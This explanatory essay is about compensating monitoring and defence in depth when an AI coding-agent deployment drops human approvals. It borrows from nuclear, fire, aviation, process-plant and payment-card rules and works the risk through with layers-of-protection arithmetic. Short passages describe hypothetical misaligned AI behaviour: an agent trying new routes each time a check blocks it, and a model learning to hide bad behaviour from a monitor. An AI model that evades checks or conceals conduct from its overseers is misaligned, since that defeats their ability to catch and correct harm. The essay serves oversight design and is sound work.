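# Compensating monitoring when an AI deployment relies on a weaker oversight control

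## What are compensating monitoring and defence in depth?

Compensating monitoring is extra observation that an operator adds to a system because another safeguard is missing or weaker than they would like. It is part of defence in depth, the wider practice of protecting against a hazard with several layers, each of which should hold if another fails. Both ideas come chiefly from nuclear engineering, financial control and computer security. They now apply to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out many steps on their own.

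A software company might use a coding agent to edit its code, run tests and install the packages it needs. At first, a developer has to approve each command before it runs. Approvals take up too much developer time, so the company stops requiring them. Instead, an automated check examines each command and blocks any that look dangerous, such as those that delete a database or send files outside the company. The company expects the check to miss some bad commands, so it adds a monitor, a second program that reads the record of the agent's activity and alerts a security engineer when something looks wrong.

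A control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from a system. In this company, the developer's approval is the preferred control, the safeguard an operator would use if it were available and practical. The automated check is the fallback control, which operators rely on when the preferred control is absent, switched off or broken. The monitor is a compensating control, meant to make up for the protection the company lost when it dropped approvals.

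A developer who clicks "approve" on everything late in the afternoon may stop fewer bad commands than a decent automated check. If so, the company has little lost protection to compensate for, but it would have to measure both to know.

The term has a stricter meaning in computer security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *compensating controls* as controls that an organisation uses "in lieu of" those in NIST's baselines (its standard sets of controls) and that give "equivalent or comparable protection". The company can install its monitor in a week, but to meet this definition it would also need reason to believe that the check and the monitor together protect it about as well as approval did.

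### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

A preventive control stops a harmful action before it takes effect. A detective control reveals the action while it is under way or afterwards, and a corrective control limits or reverses the damage. Approval and the automated check are both preventive, because no command runs until it has passed. The monitor is detective. Restoring a deleted database from a backup and revoking the agent's passwords are both corrective.

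The company has replaced one preventive control with another, probably weaker, and added a detective one. Whether this is an acceptable trade depends on what can go wrong. If the agent deletes files that are well backed up, an alarm ten minutes later still lets the company restore them with little inconvenience. But the same alarm would come too late to retrieve customer records that the agent had sent to an outside server.

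Operators can also be mistaken about which kind of control they have. The FFIEC's *Information Technology Examination Handbook* (2016), a guide for examiners from the joint council of US bank regulators, describes a bank whose managers assume that staff validate wire transfers by hand before the money moves, when staff actually do it afterwards. The check is therefore detective, but the bank has built its systems on the assumption that it is preventive. A company that describes its coding agent as "monitored" can make the same mistake, because the word covers both a monitor that holds each command for inspection and one that reads the log the next morning.

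Auditors generally prefer prevention where possible, and the US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) emphasises preventive controls. An operator may still decide to accept a gap without compensating for it. The FFIEC then asks management to record the decision, the level of risk and the name of the person accountable for accepting it. This is more honest than adding a monitor that nobody expects to work.

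### Why a monitor is not a spare safeguard

Redundancy means having a second way to do the same protective job, so that one failure does not remove the protection. If the company ran two automated checks, each able to block a command on its own, a bad command would have to get past both. If the checks also used different methods, the company would have diversity, which makes it less likely that both fail for the same reason.

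A monitor that only raises alarms can prevent harm only if it flags the harmful action, the alarm reaches a person or program with the power to intervene, and the intervention comes before the harm. The time to detect plus the time to respond must therefore be shorter than the time to harm. Suppose the monitor checks the log every five minutes and an engineer needs ten more to understand an alarm and cut off the agent's access. Harm that takes less than fifteen minutes can then be complete before anyone intervenes, and many harmful commands take seconds. The same monitor would leave plenty of time to stop an agent that gathers unnecessary access rights over two days.

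In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) base their framework on monitoring's dependence on control. They use "control" only for measures that act before or during operation, and they classify most monitoring as "oversight". In their example, anomaly detection, people do nothing until an alert arrives and then intervene. The alert prevents harm only if those people have a control they can use. Manheim and Homewood argue that real-time human oversight also requires a supervisor who understands the system and can act before the problem takes effect.

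They doubt that AI-written code meets that standard. Automated tests can check code changes and formal proofs can sometimes guarantee them, but Manheim and Homewood consider live human oversight of such changes meaningless in complex systems, because even the developers often do not understand what a change will do. Their argument is based on a literature review without measurements, and it probably overstates the difficulty for some of the harms in the coding-agent example. A monitor that is nearly useless for judging whether a change to a billing system is correct can still be useful for noticing that the agent has started to copy the customer database to an unknown address, which is much easier.

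*The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the barriers around a nuclear site contribute detection or delay, and that both need a response. The barriers are therefore not independent layers, because they all lose much of their value if the guards do not come.

The company could hold the agent's riskiest commands for a few minutes while the monitor checks them, which would lengthen the time to harm rather than shorten the time to respond. It could also let the monitor pause the agent without waiting for the engineer. The monitor would then come close to being a redundant preventive control, but it would interrupt harmless work whenever it raised a false alarm.

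### The five levels of nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have worked out defence in depth in more detail than anyone else. They began with physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. A water-cooled reactor typically has four: the fuel material itself, the metal cladding around it, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group report that engineers usually call INSAG-10, explains that barriers alone were not enough because they need protection themselves. Designers therefore added levels of defence, meaning equipment and procedures that keep the barriers intact or limit the consequences when they fail.

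Early versions of the scheme had three levels, compared with five in INSAG-10, and covered only the accidents that designers had planned for. The core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the Chernobyl explosion in 1986 led engineers to plan for worse accidents, including those in which a whole safety system is lost and radioactive material reaches the public.

| Level | What it does | Examples |
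|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevents abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, proven materials, trained staff |
| 2 | Detects failures and brings abnormal operation back to normal | Automatic limits on reactor power, relief valves, periodic tests |
| 3 | Controls the accidents that designers planned for, above all to prevent core damage | Safety systems that respond to a broken coolant pipe |
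| 4 | Keeps a severe accident from getting worse and limits releases | Filtered venting of the containment, emergency cooling with any available fresh water |
| 5 | Reduces harm to the public after a significant release | Sheltering, evacuation, control of food |

Each level acts when the one before it fails. Prevention has priority because, according to the advisory group, a plant performs worse and less predictably once it has left its normal state, so measures that keep it in that state are generally more effective than measures that deal with the aftermath. In later guidance for new plants, the IAEA said that level 2 should be reliable enough that level 3 has to act no more than about once in 100 years of a reactor's operation, and that the level 3 safety systems should fail roughly between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 demands.

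The levels group safeguards by how far an accident has progressed, which is a better measure of depth than the number of safeguards. The coding-agent company's automated check and monitor both act early, to prevent trouble or catch it quickly. If both miss a problem, the company needs later safeguards, which might be an isolated environment that limits the damage the agent can do, then tested backups, then a plan for warning customers whose data has leaked. Adding another monitor would leave those later levels empty.

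The amount of defence should also increase with the danger. INSAG-10 ties the number and strength of the lines of defence to how much radioactive material a plant holds and how easily it could spread. By the same reasoning, a coding agent that works on a copy of the code with no real data needs less protection than one with the password to the customer database.

### Independence between levels

Five levels add little protection if one event can disable several of them. INSAG-10, from the IAEA's advisers, calls the independence of the levels "a key element", and the IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) makes it a design requirement. The requirement, as reproduced in IAEA guidance, is that the levels "shall be independent as far as practicable", so that the failure of one does not reduce the effectiveness of the others.

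To achieve this, engineers install redundant equipment in separate places, so that a single fire or flood does not reach all of it. They also use different kinds of equipment, which they call diversity, because errors of design or maintenance would affect identical machines equally.

Independent levels also make it easier to show that a system is safe. When a plant has several of them, each component needs only moderate reliability, and engineers can observe its failure rate and learn from it. When the levels are few or depend on one another, some component has to be so reliable that it almost never fails, and the IAEA's advisers warned that failure data would then be hard to obtain and highly uncertain.

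The Phrase "as far as practicable" allows for levels that are not fully independent. In most reactor designs, the shutdown system and the emergency power supply each serve both level 2 and level 3. For some events, such as the sudden failure of the reactor's pressure vessel, independent levels are not feasible, and engineers rely on better materials, regular inspection and wider safety margins. The coding-agent company faces the same limits on a small scale. If its check and its monitor both depend on one log, a gap in that log causes both to miss the same activity, which is a common-cause failure.

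*Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), by the IAEA's advisory group, keeps all five levels for small modular reactors, a new class of plant, but notes that experience since 1996 has shown a need for stronger independence, redundancy and diversity in practice. It also identifies a new weakness in sites with several small reactors, which may share a control room or a pool, and this can make them more prone to failing together.

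### Compensating for a known gap

The nuclear sources do not straightforwardly support the coding-agent company. The advisory group describes layers as a way to ensure that a failure is "compensated for or corrected", but it means failures that turn up during operation, not gaps that the operator knows about or has chosen. In the group's view, having several elements of defence does not justify running a plant without one of them, and good accident management at level 4 may not be used to excuse a poor design at the levels before it. Under the IAEA's guidance for new plants, designers likewise may not weaken some levels because they trust others, and the extra features for extreme conditions are meant to reinforce the plant, not to make up for unreliable safety systems.

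A company that drops approvals because it has a monitor is doing roughly what these nuclear documents forbid. NIST's definition allows it if the monitor provides comparable protection. Most mistakes by a coding agent are easy to undo, so a ban on substitution would be hard to defend for them. The nuclear position is more persuasive where an agent can do something large and irreversible, because the operator may not learn that the protection wasn't comparable until there is an accident.

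### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason supplied the best-known picture of how layers of defence fail. In *Human error*, written for doctors, Reason (2000) compared each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through them all. The comparison quickly became popular. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* quotes the safety expert Ronald Westrum, who recalled a conference where six speakers in a row had shown it.

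Reason gave two causes for the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as slips, mistakes and breaches of procedure. Their effects are immediate and usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and the writers of procedures, and they can lie dormant for years before they combine with an active failure. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues trace the distinction to Reason's earlier book, *Human Error*, where he called latent conditions "latent failures". The operators at Chernobyl committed active failures when they switched off one safety system after another, but Reason insisted that virtually all such acts have a history that goes back through the organisation.

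In the coding-agent company, an engineer who dismisses a genuine alarm commits an active failure. The latent failures came earlier, when managers dropped approvals, somebody set the monitor to flag so many harmless commands that the engineer stopped trusting its alarms, and nobody arranged cover for the night. Reason listed understaffing and untrustworthy alarms among the latent conditions, so a badly tuned monitor can itself be a hole in the defences. He found the distinction useful because people can find and repair latent conditions before anything happens, whereas the exact form of an active failure is hard to foresee.

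The picture is limited for AI because it draws attention to randomness, as *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes, and away from deliberate action. Holes should rarely line up by chance, but an agent that tries a new route each time a check blocks it, or an outsider who probes the agent for weaknesses, will find a way through more often.

### How AI deployments end up with a weaker control

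An AI deployment can lose a preferred control, or never have it, in several ordinary ways:

- The operator removes approval steps because waiting for a person slows the agent down.
- Engineers switch safeguards off for a test, often to find out what the model can do without them, and the test system turns out to have more access than they thought.
- A model's written reasoning, the intermediate steps that many models produce before they act, becomes shorter or harder to read, and a monitor that relied on it has less to go on.
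- A customer's contract bars the provider from keeping logs, so the provider cannot review afterwards what the model did.
- The mechanism for stopping the system works only if a person notices the problem and reaches for it in time.

Most of these are latent conditions in Reason's sense. Someone decided on them, or could have known about them, before any harm occurred, so the operator can compensate in advance. The remedy depends on the condition. If a contract forbids logs, a monitor that reads logs is no use, and the provider has to catch harmful actions as they happen. If the stop mechanism depends on a person, better detection helps only if the alarm reaches someone who is awake.

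### Defence in depth at AI companies

AI developers now describe their own safeguards as defence in depth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, is an early example. It sets out a plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. To prevent people from misusing the model, they would train it to refuse harmful requests and surround it with monitoring and access restrictions, a combination they call "defense in depth". They define monitoring as both detecting attempts to reach a dangerous capability and acting to prevent severe harm from them.

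Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. The first is to train a model that does not pursue harmful goals. The second is to limit the damage if training fails, using monitoring and access control and treating the model as computer security staff would treat an untrusted insider. They leave mistakes, where the system does harm without knowing it, mostly to standard safety engineering, such as staged deployment and shields that verify an action is safe. Much of what could go wrong with an ordinary coding agent would be a mistake in this sense, and the company's automated check is one such shield.

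Shah and colleagues describe the plan as exploratory, and it shows what Google DeepMind intended more than how well the layers work. They share the nuclear engineers' concern with independence, and want the people who attack the safeguards in tests to be separate from the people who build them, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots. They also caution against using a monitor's verdicts to train the model, because the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of giving it up, in which case training, the first line of defence, would have weakened monitoring, the second.

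## What do other industries require when a safeguard is out of service?

When a safeguard is missing at a reactor, on an airliner or in a chemical plant, regulators and standards bodies have usually decided much of the response in advance. Their rules cover what has to replace the safeguard, how long the replacement may last and when the operation has to stop. The rules differ between industries, partly because some safeguards are awaiting repair and others will never be restored.

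### Nuclear power

The strictest rule is in the IAEA's design requirements for nuclear plants. Like its advisory group, the IAEA does not let a plant keep running without one level of defence just because the others still work. Every level must stay available, and any exception must be justified for a particular mode of operation.

But each level contains many pieces of equipment, which can break or need maintenance. US nuclear plants handle this through technical specifications in their operating licences. These include limiting conditions for operation, which define the lowest equipment performance at which the plant can run safely. Under federal regulations (eCFR), an operator who no longer meets one of these conditions must shut the reactor down or follow a remedial action that the specifications permit.

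The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sorts the actions required when a safeguard is out of service into three types: restoring the equipment, taking the reactor out of the operating state in which the condition applies, and imposing compensatory measures. Most actions have a deadline, called a completion time. If the operator misses the deadline for a repair, the NRC may require a shutdown.

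For example, many reactors have duplicate sets of pumps and pipes, called trains, that can spray water inside the containment after an accident to lower the pressure. The model specifications for plants designed by Combustion Engineering allowed an operator 72 hours to repair one broken spray train. The NRC later drew up a model application for operators who wanted to request seven days.

During those hours the plant relies mainly on the other train, which it already had, and the deadline limits how long it does so. Suppose an accident that needs the spray happens once in 1,000 years of operation. The chance that it happens during a 72-hour repair is about 1 in 120,000, and during a seven-day repair about 1 in 52,000. Even then, the plant would lose its spray altogether only if the other train also failed. If the operator never repaired the broken train, the plant would face this risk all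 year round.

A plant must shut down by default when the specifications do not cover a situation or the operator cannot do what they require. Under the NRC's 1980 wording, a plant had one hour to reach hot standby, six more to reach hot shutdown and another 30 to reach cold shutdown, for a total of 37 hours. Specifications at individual plants now differ.

Operators base their specifications on model texts, such as NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021) for Westinghouse plants, and need a licence amendment to change them. For faults on an NRC list, such as the loss of one emergency feedwater train, operators can join a programme that lets them calculate the deadline instead of using the one in their specifications. They use the plant's own risk model to work out how long it can tolerate the fault, up to 30 days.

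### Fire protection

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) writes codes that many US states and cities adopt as law. Under its *Life Safety Code*, when a required fire alarm is out of service for more than four hours in any 24, the building's owner must notify the local authority and either evacuate the building or post a fire watch. A fire watch is a person who looks for signs of fire in the unprotected areas. For sprinklers, the association's maintenance standard, NFPA 25, sets the threshold at ten hours and gives the owner two more options, a temporary water supply or an approved programme to control fuel and sources of ignition.

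The hours in these fire codes set how long a safeguard can be out of service before compensating measures must start, whereas a nuclear completion time limits how long a plant may keep operating with a safeguard out. Once a building has an approved fire watch, the codes set no deadline for restoring the sprinklers.

Nuclear plants use fire watches too. According to NRC's *Compensatory and Alternative Regulatory Measures for Nuclear Power Plant Fire Protection (CARMEN-FIRE)*, a 2015 reference work, people on watch can remove rubbish or stop unsafe welding before a fire starts. If one does start, they can report its size, source and exact location, which a smoke detector cannot. The original nuclear specifications, from about 1978, gave a plant one hour after discovering a fault to put such measures in place.

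An hourly patrol is usually acceptable where automatic fire detection still works. Where it doesn't, the plant generally needs a continuous watch. One plant defined "continuous" as a visit at least every 15 minutes, but in 1998 the NRC's staff disagreed and said the person has to stay in the area. The coding-agent company has the same problem if it calls its monitoring continuous when the monitor checks the log every five minutes.

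A fire watch is a better substitute for a smoke detector than for a sprinkler or a fireproof wall. The NRC therefore does not normally accept a watch alone when a fault could prevent the reactor from shutting down safely during a fire. It expects the plant to supplement or replace the watch with something closer to the lost protection, such as a temporary barrier. The plant can replace a measure that is not in its technical specifications without prior approval, but it has to evaluate the alternative against the original.

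### Aviation

Airliners often fly with some equipment broken. For each type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a master list of equipment that may be inoperative and the conditions under which the aircraft may still fly. Each airline writes its own minimum equipment list, which must be at least as strict, and the FAA approves it. Any equipment that is needed for airworthiness but is not on the airline's list must work before departure.

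Each item on the list falls into one of four repair categories. Airlines must repair category B items within three days, category C within ten and category D within 120, not counting the day the crew or mechanics found the fault. Each category A item has its own limit. An airline can extend the limits for categories B and C with the FAA's authorisation, but not those for A or D. If an item isn't repaired in time, the aircraft stays on the ground unless the FAA gives special permission to fly it somewhere for repair.

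Some entries require mechanics to secure the faulty part, and others require the crew to follow a different operating procedure. The compensation can also be to use the aircraft less. If the weather radar is broken, for example, a US airline may not dispatch the aircraft at night or on instruments along a route where it expects thunderstorms. The airline gives up the flights for which the radar matters most instead of having to find an equally good substitute.

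Permitted faults that are harmless individually can be dangerous together, so the FAA expects airlines to consider how inoperative items affect one another and how much work they add for the crew. An AI operator would need a similar rule, since it might approve a weaker sandbox in March and a contract that bars logging in June without anyone considering their combined effect.

### Process plants

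Chemical plants and refineries use automatic safety functions that bring a process to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. A high-pressure trip, for instance, closes the feed to a vessel before the pressure can burst it. Technicians sometimes have to bypass a trip to test or repair it while the plant is running.

The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61511 (2016) requires staff who detect a dangerous fault to take compensating measures that keep the operation safe. If they cannot, they must bring the process to a safe state. For a bypass, the plant needs a hazard analysis showing that the compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. The plant's procedures must also give operators the maximum time for the bypass and the steps to take before, during and after it.

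While the pressure trip is bypassed, the plant might station an operator at a second gauge and authorize them to close the feed by hand. This would be adequate only if pressure rises slowly enough for a person to react. Engineers often estimate how much protection the bypass removes and how much the operator adds using layers of protection analysis, which assigns each safeguard a share of the risk reduction.

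IEC 61511 has no equivalent of the ten-day or 72-hour limits. Each plant sets its own maximum bypass time, and its own managers normally authorise the bypass. This suits an industry with thousands of different processes, but the people who approve an extension may also lose money if production stops.

### Payment cards and computer security

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) binds businesses that handle card data. A business can use a compensating control when a documented technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement as written. In version 4 of the standard, the control has to pass several tests:

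- It meets the intent and rigour of the original requirement.
- It provides a similar level of defence.
- It goes "above and beyond" what the standard already requires.
- It addresses the extra risk of not meeting the requirement.
- It works now and in future, so a business cannot use it to excuse a check that it failed to carry out months ago.

The business fills in a worksheet describing the constraint, the risk, the control, and how it tested and will maintain the control. An assessor evaluates the control every year. If the assessor rejects it, the business has not met the requirement.

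The standard's worked example uses monitoring. A company has servers on which administrators would have to share one account with full privileges, so nobody could tell who had done what. The company requires them to log in under their own names first and run administrative commands through a program that records each one. This lets the company trace actions to a person, which was the purpose of the original requirement.

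I would expect an AI developer to fail the "above and beyond" test more often than the others if its reports list existing safeguards whenever one is missing. A coding-agent company that drops approvals could not compensate with logs it already has to keep for other reasons, but it could count a new monitor that reads those logs.

NIST's definition of equivalent or comparable protection is close to the PCI tests. Its guidance for federal systems also requires organizations to explain why they are not using the baseline control and how the substitute gives equivalent protection, and to accept the remaining risk. Neither scheme requires a compensating control to end when a repair is complete.

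### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Trigger | Compensation | Time limit | Who authorises it | If the operator cannot comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Equipment falls below a limiting condition | The action in the specifications | Varies by item; 72 hours in the spray example | NRC, through the licence | Shut down |
| Fire protection | Alarm out for over 4 hours in 24, or sprinklers for over 10 | Fire watch; more options for sprinklers | None; continues until repair | Local authority approves the watch | Evacuate |
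| Aviation | A listed item is inoperative | Maintenance or crew procedures, or limits on flying | 3, 10 or 120 days, or an individual limit | FAA approves the list | Ground the aircraft |
| Process plants | A dangerous fault or a bypass | Measures that a hazard analysis supports | The plant sets a maximum for a bypass | Usually plant managers | Bring the process to a safe state |
| Payment cards | A documented constraint prevents compliance | A control with a similar level of defence | None; annual assessment | Assessor evaluates the control | The business fails the requirement |

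In all five regimes, the compensating measure is tied to a particular safeguard and the hazard it protects against, and the operator must leave a record that others can check. The four physical industries also have a safe state to fall back on, such as an empty building or a grounded aircraft.

Nuclear and payment card rules differ most in how long they allow the original safeguard to be missing. A reactor with one spray train has less protection than usual, and the NRC accepts this because the repair is short. A card business may keep a compensating control for years because it has shown an assessor that the control protects about as well as the original. An AI operator that keeps a stopgap for years without showing this can't justify it on either ground.

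### The fire watches that lasted for years

In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008), an audit of fire protection at US reactors, the fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including over 600 that were important to safety. New rules in 1980 required older plants to protect one set of the cables and equipment needed for shutdown. Plants could put that set behind a barrier that would withstand fire for three hours, or behind a one-hour barrier in an area with detectors and sprinklers. They could also separate it from other systems by more than 20 feet, again with detectors and sprinklers.

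Many nuclear plants wrapped their cables in a fire barrier called Thermo-Lag. NRC's *Overview of Fire Barriers* recounts that Thermo-Lag failed tests in 1989, after staff at the River Bend plant noticed it deteriorating. More tests in 1992 showed that barriers rated for one hour and three hours did not reliably protect the cables. The NRC asked plants to compensate for the weak barriers and to plan a permanent remedy.

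Fire watches were the quickest response, and the NRC reported that by 1998 every plant with Thermo-Lag had them around the clock. The agency had begun asking for plans and schedules in 1992 and was now concerned about slow progress at some plants. It turned to confirmatory orders, which make an agreed schedule binding, and the operator of the South Texas plant accepted one.

Critics thought the watches were a poor substitute from the start. In 1996 Paul Gunter of the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group, argued that hourly patrols were not an effective compensatory measure, according to the group's press release. A petition about the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio also claimed, according to the NRC's summary, that hourly watches "do not replace fire barrier material and do not prevent fires".

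The petitioner was right about the barrier, because a fire that starts just after a patrol leaves can burn for an hour before the next one arrives, which is as long as a one-hour barrier is supposed to last. Working smoke detectors would shorten the delay, but somebody would still have to put the fire out before it reached the cables. The claim that fire watches do not prevent fires is weaker, because removing fire hazards is part of a fire watch's job.

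Some plants also compensated by planning for workers to operate equipment by hand during a fire. Officials told GAO that most plants using these manual actions began doing so in the mid-1990s, in response to Thermo-Lag's failure. One site relied on 584 of them, with NRC approval. Staff at another said they would have to complete more than 20 within 25 minutes to shut down safely. In 2004 NIRS complained that plants, including some under the 1998 orders, had adopted such actions without approval instead of making the repairs they had promised. The NRC later gave plants until March 2009 to obtain exemptions or change their designs.

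In 1999, inspectors at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina questioned the test record of a second cable wrap, Hemyc, and NRC tests completed in 2005 showed that it did not meet its rating. The local campaign group NC WARN (2008) accused the agency of letting the plant put off corrections for 16 years, despite its owner's repeated promises to replace both materials.

GAO's auditors could not determine how many compensatory measures had lasted for years because the NRC had no central database of them. They found that most measures then in use were fire watches, many of which dated back to the problems with Thermo-Lag and Hemyc. At one reactor, staff had used fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals around openings in fire barriers. The NRC had told plants to make repairs promptly, but its rules did not limit how long a fire watch could substitute for a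 repair.

GAO recommended that the NRC limit how long compensatory measures can stay in place. In April 2009 the NRC replied that adequate compensatory measures give "comparable protection" regardless of how long they last, and that it considered the recommendation closed. In 2012 GAO found that the NRC had taken other steps but had not implemented the recommendation. That year the NRC defined "long term" measures as those in place for more than 18 months, so that it could track them.

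The NRC's reply would be reasonable if there were evidence that the watches protected the cables about as well as a working barrier. Without that evidence, "adequate" is only an assumption. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the agency's position that these measures are temporary and do not permanently replace a requirement. One of its commissioners had said in 2007 that they were not the safest or most transparent way to handle the problem.

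Nuclear plants reported 125 fires from 1995 to 2007, and according to the NRC, none threatened a safe shutdown. But most of these fires were away from the important areas or happened while the reactor was already shut down for refuelling, so they were a weak test of whether a fire watch could substitute for a fire barrier.

I think incentives better explain the delay. An operator with a broken spray train has to repair it within days or stop selling electricity. An operator with defective cable wrap could keep the reactor running by paying people to patrol, which removed the pressure to replace the wrap at a much higher upfront cost.

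### What carries over to AI

A company that runs a coding agent could adopt much of this without new data. It could write its own minimum equipment list before anything breaks. The list might allow the agent to work without its monitor for a day, after which it must stop, if it has no access to customer data and cannot release code. Stopping a coding agent is usually much easier than shutting down a reactor, so the company has less excuse for extending the deadline.

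It could also borrow the "above and beyond" test from payment cards and keep a register of every open compensating measure, which the NRC lacked. Someone who does not depend on the agent's output should approve extensions. The deadlines can be rough. Aviation applies the same ten-day limit to a wide range of equipment, and even a somewhat arbitrary limit would have helped with the fire watches.

The trigger for compensating measures is harder to copy. A broken pump is often obvious, but Thermo-Lag looked the same on the wall whether or not it could stop a fire. An automated check on an agent's commands can also run all day and miss the commands that matter. The company would need to test the check regularly and treat a poor result as an outage, even though nothing has crashed.

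Other features depend on failure data. To calculate a completion time, or show that a bypass leaves the risk low enough, a plant needs a rough idea of how often the hazard arises and how often each safeguard fails. Pumps and valves have long service histories that provide this data. But an AI agent may change with the next model release, and an attacker can look for whatever its safeguards miss, so last year's miss rate may be a poor guide to this year's.

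Older industries do not always have good data either. Experts told GAO that reactor fires were too rare to provide much real-world evidence for fire risk assessments. An AI company, by contrast, can test its check on thousands of harmful commands in a day. The results show how the check handles those commands, but the company still has to judge whether real failures will resemble them.

This matters most for a company that drops approvals permanently. It has no repair to wait for, so it can't justify the gap as a short outage. It has to show comparable protection, which requires the data it is least likely to have. It could still treat the arrangement as temporary. For example, permission to run without approvals could expire after three months unless tests by then show that the check and the monitor work about as well as approvals.

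## How much risk does an added monitor remove?

To show that its check and monitor together protect about as well as approvals did, the coding-agent company has to estimate how many harmful actions would get through under each arrangement. Chemical engineers make this kind of estimate with layers of protection analysis, which they developed in the 1990s. They treat an accident as a sequence in which something goes wrong and then every safeguard that could have stopped it fails.

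### Layers of protection analysis

In 2005 petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield depot in England, and the vapour exploded. The Process Safety Leadership Group, a British body that worked on the lessons of the disaster, explained in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* how to apply the method to such tanks.

Engineers first choose one accident, such as an overflow followed by an explosion, and estimate how many people it would kill. They then list everything that could start it (the initiating events) and give each one a frequency. For a human error, the frequency is the number of times a year someone does the task multiplied by the chance of getting it wrong. A weekly task with a 1% chance of error gives 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 errors a year.

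Next, they list the layers that could stop the error from becoming an explosion. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. Suppose an alarm with an operator's response fails one time in 10 and an automatic shut-off fails one time in 100. An explosion like Buncefield's also seems to need calm weather, so suppose that this holds one time in 10 and that any large cloud of vapour then ignites. With these invented figures, the frequency of an explosion is:

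0.52 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000052 a year, or about once in 19,000 years.

Engineers repeat the calculation for every other initiating event, add up the results and compare the total with a tolerable frequency. Under the leadership group's guidance, the risk of an accident that would kill between two and ten people is broadly acceptable if the accident is expected less than once in a million years. Between once in 10,000 and once in a million years, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. The example falls in this band, so the operator would have to consider another layer. To bring the frequency down to once in a million years, that layer would have to fail no more than about once in 52 demands.

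The arithmetic is easy, but the list of initiating events can be incomplete. According to the leadership group, a review of earlier analyses found that companies had overlooked some causes of an overflow, and so may have underestimated how often their safeguards would be needed. An AI company can make the same mistake if it counts only the kinds of harm it has already seen.

### What counts as a layer

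Engineers can multiply by a layer's failure probability only if the layer passes several tests:

- It is effective. It must detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from another layer. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, shortens this to "detect – think – do".
- It is independent. It cannot share a sensor, an operator or a valve with another layer, or with whatever caused the problem.
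- It is dependable. Evidence supports the failure probability that the operator claims for it, preferably evidence from the same site.
- It is auditable. Regular tests and records show that it still works as well as it did at first.

A high-level alarm on a tank fails the first test because it only detects the problem. Similarly, the coding-agent company's monitor, the engineer who reads its alarms and the means of cutting off the agent's access together count as one layer.

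Engineers assume that a safety layer that depends on a person reduces risk only modestly. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts the typical chance that an operator fails to take the correct action at one in 10. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, it may fall to one in 100. But under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that wants to claim more than a tenfold reduction in risk must design and manage the alarm and the operator's response as a full safety system. This limit applies to the whole layer, so a nearly perfect sensor does not raise it.

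*LOPA and Human Reliability* reports that some companies give a human response no credit at all, partly because human error is hard to estimate and measure. According to Chambers, fuel depots before Buncefield relied on operators alone, both to control the filling of tanks and to respond when it went wrong. Afterwards they also had an electromechanical last layer of protection.

### The coding-agent calculation

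The same method works for the coding agent. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the agent takes 1,000,000 actions a year, and 10,000 of them would do harm if nobody checked them. Developers who approve each command miss 1% of the harmful ones, so 100 get through. The automated check misses 10%, so 1,000 get through. To restore the original protection, the monitor and the people who respond to its alerts have to stop 900 of those 1,000, or 90%.

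Suppose the monitor flags 95% of the 1,000 harmful actions and engineers act in time on 80% of those alarms. They then stop 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, of the harmful actions, and the other 240 still take effect.

| Arrangement | Share flagged | Share of alarms acted on in time | Harmful actions that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer approval | – | – | 100 |
| Automated check alone | – | – | 1,000 |
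| Check and monitor | 95% | 80% | 240 |
| Check and a perfect monitor | 100% | 80% | 200 |
| Check and monitor, with a better response | 95% | 95% | About 98 |

The monitor is well worth having because it removes about three-quarters of the risk that the check leaves, but the company still has 2.4 times as much harm as before. In the chemical engineers' terms, the new layer fails 24% of the time and reduces risk by a factor of about four, less than half the usual maximum for an alarm with a human response. Even a perfect monitor would leave 200 harmful actions, so improving the monitor would hardly help, and the company should spend its money on the response instead.

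In general, the share of the fallback's misses that the added monitor must stop is one minus the ratio of the preferred control's miss rate to the fallback's. This share depends heavily on how good the preferred control was. If developers missed 5% of harmful commands rather than 1%, the monitor would have to stop only half of what the check lets through. If they missed 10%, the monitor would not have to stop any of it.

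Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, a model that judges whether each action is dangerous, replaces most of the user's approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review by an average user clicking through prompts on every measure tested. Anthropic had conceded earlier, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. A company should decide in advance which kind of user to compare its new arrangement with, because choosing a careless one can make the gap between the old and new arrangements almost disappear.

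### The conditional miss rate

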